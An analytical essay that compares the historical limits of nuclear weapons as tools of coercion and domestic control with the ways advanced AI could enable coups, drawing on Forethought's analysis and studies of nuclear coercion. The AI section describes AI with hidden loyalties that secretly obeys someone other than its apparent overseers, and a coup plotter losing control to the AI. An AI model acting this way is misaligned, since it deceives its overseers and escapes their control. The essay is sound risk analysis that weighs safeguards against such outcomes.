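For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had nuclear weapons, so it had the best chance any country has had to dominate others with them. But it had very few bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the crisis over Berlin, gives totals of 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them. The assembly teams could finish two bombs a day, so preparing all 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late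 that year, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target.

The Soviet army, meanwhile, could probably have overrun most of Western Europe within months. In May 1949, a US military committee reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

The bomb did not make Soviet negotiators more willing to compromise. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, joked to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov didn't stop stalling. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Molotov joked back to show that the threat would win no concessions. Holloway writes that Stalin became more stubborn after Hiroshima because he thought that giving way would look weak and invite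 more pressure. Truman suggested in his memoirs that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 by threatening to drop the bomb, but Perkovich (2017) points out in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* that he never made such a threat.

Still, the American monopoly seems to have made Stalin careful. He gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew from Iran, and dropped his demands on Turkey. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes between Berlin and western Germany, but when American and British planes supplied the city, it accepted defeat rather than fight. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this restraint partly to the monopoly, but notes that there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought about a nuclear response over Berlin. Holloway adds that the bomb gave Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe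 in the NATO treaty of 1949.

So the monopoly probably helped the United States protect its allies, but it did not let Washington dictate to the Soviet Union. Truman never tried very hard to use it that way. He made no explicit nuclear threats against Moscow, and his government rejected preventive war. A more aggressive government with the 170 bombs the United States had in 1949 might have demanded more.

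### Do nuclear threats work?

In the *Standoffs* chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. The table also includes their figures for territorial disputes, which Perkovich reports.

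| | With the nuclear advantage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded, when the challenger had nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Threats that succeeded, when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% |
| Crises in which a nuclear-armed challenger made a show of force | 78% | 74% |
| Territorial disputes in which a nuclear-armed state won concessions | 35% | 36% |

After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for other differences, such as conventional strength and what was at stake, the gap in success rates was no longer statistically significant. The data therefore don't show that nuclear weapons make threats either more or less effective.

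Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that a state using coercion usually wants something, such as territory or hostages, that a nuclear attack would probably destroy. The United States could have destroyed Tehran in 1979, but that would have killed the American diplomats it wanted back. A nuclear attack would also turn much of the world against the attacker, and the coercing state rarely has enough at stake to accept that.

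Kroenig reached a very different result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He argues that a superior state would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 2 to each side, and that the stronger side would lose 20 in a nuclear war and the weaker side 40. The stronger side should accept up to about a 9% chance of war to win, while the weaker side should give up at about 5%.

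Kroenig also thinks Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are flawed. In a blog post the same year, Kroenig objected that some of their results implied that weaker states were better at coercion. This could be because weak states have good reason not to make threats they expect to fail. But Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this kind of selection and found that it changed their results very little.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Kroenig asks who won a crisis, and Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether a target obeyed a demand. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, point out that most cases in each dataset involved no nuclear threat. They found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened nuclear attack, openly or tacitly. Three of the ten (30%) plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, and a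 Soviet threat to China in 1969. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

More recent work tends to support the skeptics. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds that having the larger arsenal is associated with victory only when the two arsenals are similar in size. A much weaker state would give in before a crisis began unless it cared enough to run enormous risks. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that supporters of superiority use historical evidence selectively.

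Even if Kroenig is right, winning a crisis gives a country much less power than ruling the loser would. After Kennedy got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, Fidel Castro's government stayed in power for decades.

### Why a bomb cannot run a country

Governing takes constant small acts of force and administration. Police have to arrest one person and leave the neighbors alone, and tax officials have to learn who earned what. A nuclear weapon can do neither, and using one would destroy the incomes the ruler wanted to tax. A ruler whose army mutinied could in theory bomb its barracks, but other soldiers would have to carry out the order.

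In August 1991 the Soviet defense minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev and cut him off from his nuclear command briefcase. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament in Moscow, and elite troops would not storm it. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, but they were useless to the plotters in this situation, and the coup collapsed within three days.

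### The president as monarch

Some scholars, including the Harvard literary scholar Elaine Scarry in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), argue that nuclear weapons did concentrate power at home, by changing who decides about war. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), Scarry says that these weapons leave the population with no control over whether the country goes to war. She calls the American president, in effect, an elected monarch in *The Floor of the World* (2014).

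Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the secrecy of the Manhattan Project became a model for the modern presidency and let presidents escape much of Congress's control. Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), thinks nuclear weapons push any government towards despotism, because one person has to decide very quickly whether to use them and the people who would die have no say.

Their best example is the president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack. The president can consult military advisers, but they must pass on and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) notes that this power rests on federal statutes as well as the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

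The president's sole authority began partly as a way to restrain the military. CrimeReads describes a showdown in July 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, between Truman and senior defense officials over who should have custody of the bombs. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands. In November 1950, Truman seemed to suggest to reporters that General Douglas MacArthur might decide whether to use the bomb in Korea. Holloway writes that the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington for reassurance that the decision would stay with the president.

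Richard Nixon reportedly boasted in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. That power did not save his presidency, and he resigned that August to avoid impeachment. His defense secretary, James Schlesinger, later said he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. But when Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, the air force discharged him.

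Scarry is right that launch authority leaves the public and Congress out of an enormous decision. But a president cannot use it to jail an opponent or stay in office after losing an election, so "monarch" overstates the power it gives. *Absolute power*, Business Standard's review of her book, also finds useful insights in it but does not find it persuasive overall. Wills's argument is harder to dismiss, because habits of secrecy and emergency power can spread to the rest of government.

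A president's nuclear power also still depends on people. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear communications cites an estimate that about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support that power, and thousands of people operate them.

### Three ways to seize power with AI

AI could do much of the work that a bomb can't. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking to take over a country, including an established democracy.

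Obedient AI could most directly let one person rule others by replacing soldiers and officials with AI loyal to that person. Even dictators need people to fight, run the government and keep the economy going, and those people can refuse. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because it fears a rival. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when they conflict.

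Obedience makes this danger worse because it removes the chance of refusal. Suppose a president needs ten commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 11% (0.8<sup>10</sup>). If obedient machines replaced eight of the commanders, that chance would rise to 64%, and if they replaced all ten, to 100%. In reality officers watch one another, which may protect an established democracy even better than the example suggests. According to Forethought, coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

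Unreliable AI would be less useful to someone plotting a coup, because it might fail at the crucial moment. The plotter might still try, and could then lose control to the AI after the coup. Obedient AI would remove that risk. It could also keep the new ruler in power, because strikes matter less when machines do the work, and the ruler could eventually replace even the people who helped with the coup.

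Forethought wants military AI that refuses to take part in a coup, even when a leader insists the orders are legal. Such a system could still be obedient if its controller were an institution bound by law rather than whoever is in charge. But someone has to decide what the law requires. Current military AI only follows instructions and leaves legal judgments to human operators, and commanders may not want to trust a machine to make those judgments.

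AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while obeying someone other than the people who think they control it. This danger therefore also depends on obedience.

The third danger is that a few people have sole access to AI far better than anyone else has. They could use it to hack an army's machines, design new weapons without employees who might warn the public, plan propaganda, or find weaknesses in a constitution. The AI would have to obey them, but no army or government would need to adopt it first. Forethought says a leading project might eventually run millions of systems more capable than any human expert, all working for one person.

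Forethought expected access to become more concentrated as costs rose, governments centralized their projects, and the leading developer used AI to speed up its own research. Access has not become more concentrated so far, since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. But that gap could matter much more if AI research sped up sharply. Companies also use their models before releasing them. Access can narrow for good reasons too. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview helped defenders, but it also concentrated access to a powerful hacking tool.

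### Launch orders and model releases

Gibbons compares a president's launch order to an executive's release of a model, as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Her comparison fits misuse better than power seizure, because releasing a dangerous model gives other people control of it. An executive who wanted to seize power would have more reason to keep the best model private. That would be much harder for the public to notice than a release, and Forethought pointed out in 2025 that companies had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do.

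### What could stop a coup?

Armies adopt new technology slowly and have good reasons to be careful with machines that might turn on them. Forethought accepts this but thinks competition between states will push armies to move faster. It also notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so a country could be in danger long before it had replaced most of its soldiers with machines. Slow adoption would do less to stop a group with exclusive access to AI, although such a group would still have to build weapons or find machines to hack.

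Laws could forbid any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, and require AI companies to let outsiders test their models. But a popular leader might weaken such laws before breaking them, or persuade courts to allow more automation during an emergency. Law works best while leaders still need judges, officials and soldiers to carry out orders, so governments would have to pass these rules before AI replaced those people.

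Rival institutions may be a stronger safeguard. Legislatures, courts, local governments and competing companies could all resist, especially if they had good AI of their own. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers for this reason, but this helps only if each supplier's machines can be stopped by the others. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of coming under a plotter's control. If a coup needs two of the three, the risk is about 3%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. If any one supplier's machines are enough, using three raises the risk to about 27%.

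Foreign governments could also limit what a plotter did after a successful coup. Forethought warns that a coup in the country with the best AI might eventually lead to control over the rest of the world. But AI would first have to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents, and Fearon thinks it is unlikely to do so.

Some people would go further and give everyone access to advanced AI. In July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Wide access would make it harder for one group to gain a decisive advantage, but it would also raise the risk of misuse. Forethought's compromise is to give several independent institutions, rather than everyone, access to the strongest systems so that the institutions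 keep one another in check.

These safeguards could greatly lower the risk, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody has tried to seize a country using AI that can replace an army.

### Why the nuclear record is silent

No one has used nuclear weapons to seize control of a country, but this isn't evidence that the risk of AI-enabled coups is either low or high. A bomb cannot replace soldiers and officials, so we would expect no nuclear coups whether AI-enabled coups were likely or almost impossible. Samuel Martin rated a lasting worldwide dictatorship less plausible than war, but that judgment came largely from intuition. The history of coups and of soldiers who refused orders, as in Moscow in 1991, is more relevant than the nuclear precedent, although it only covers rulers who needed people to carry out their orders.

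The history of launch authority offers a narrower lesson about how long a concentration of power can last once a government has built its procedures around it. More than 75 years after Truman kept the bomb from his generals, the president alone can still order its use. Gibbons notes that polls show most Americans are uncomfortable with this sole authority, that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was for nuclear weapons.
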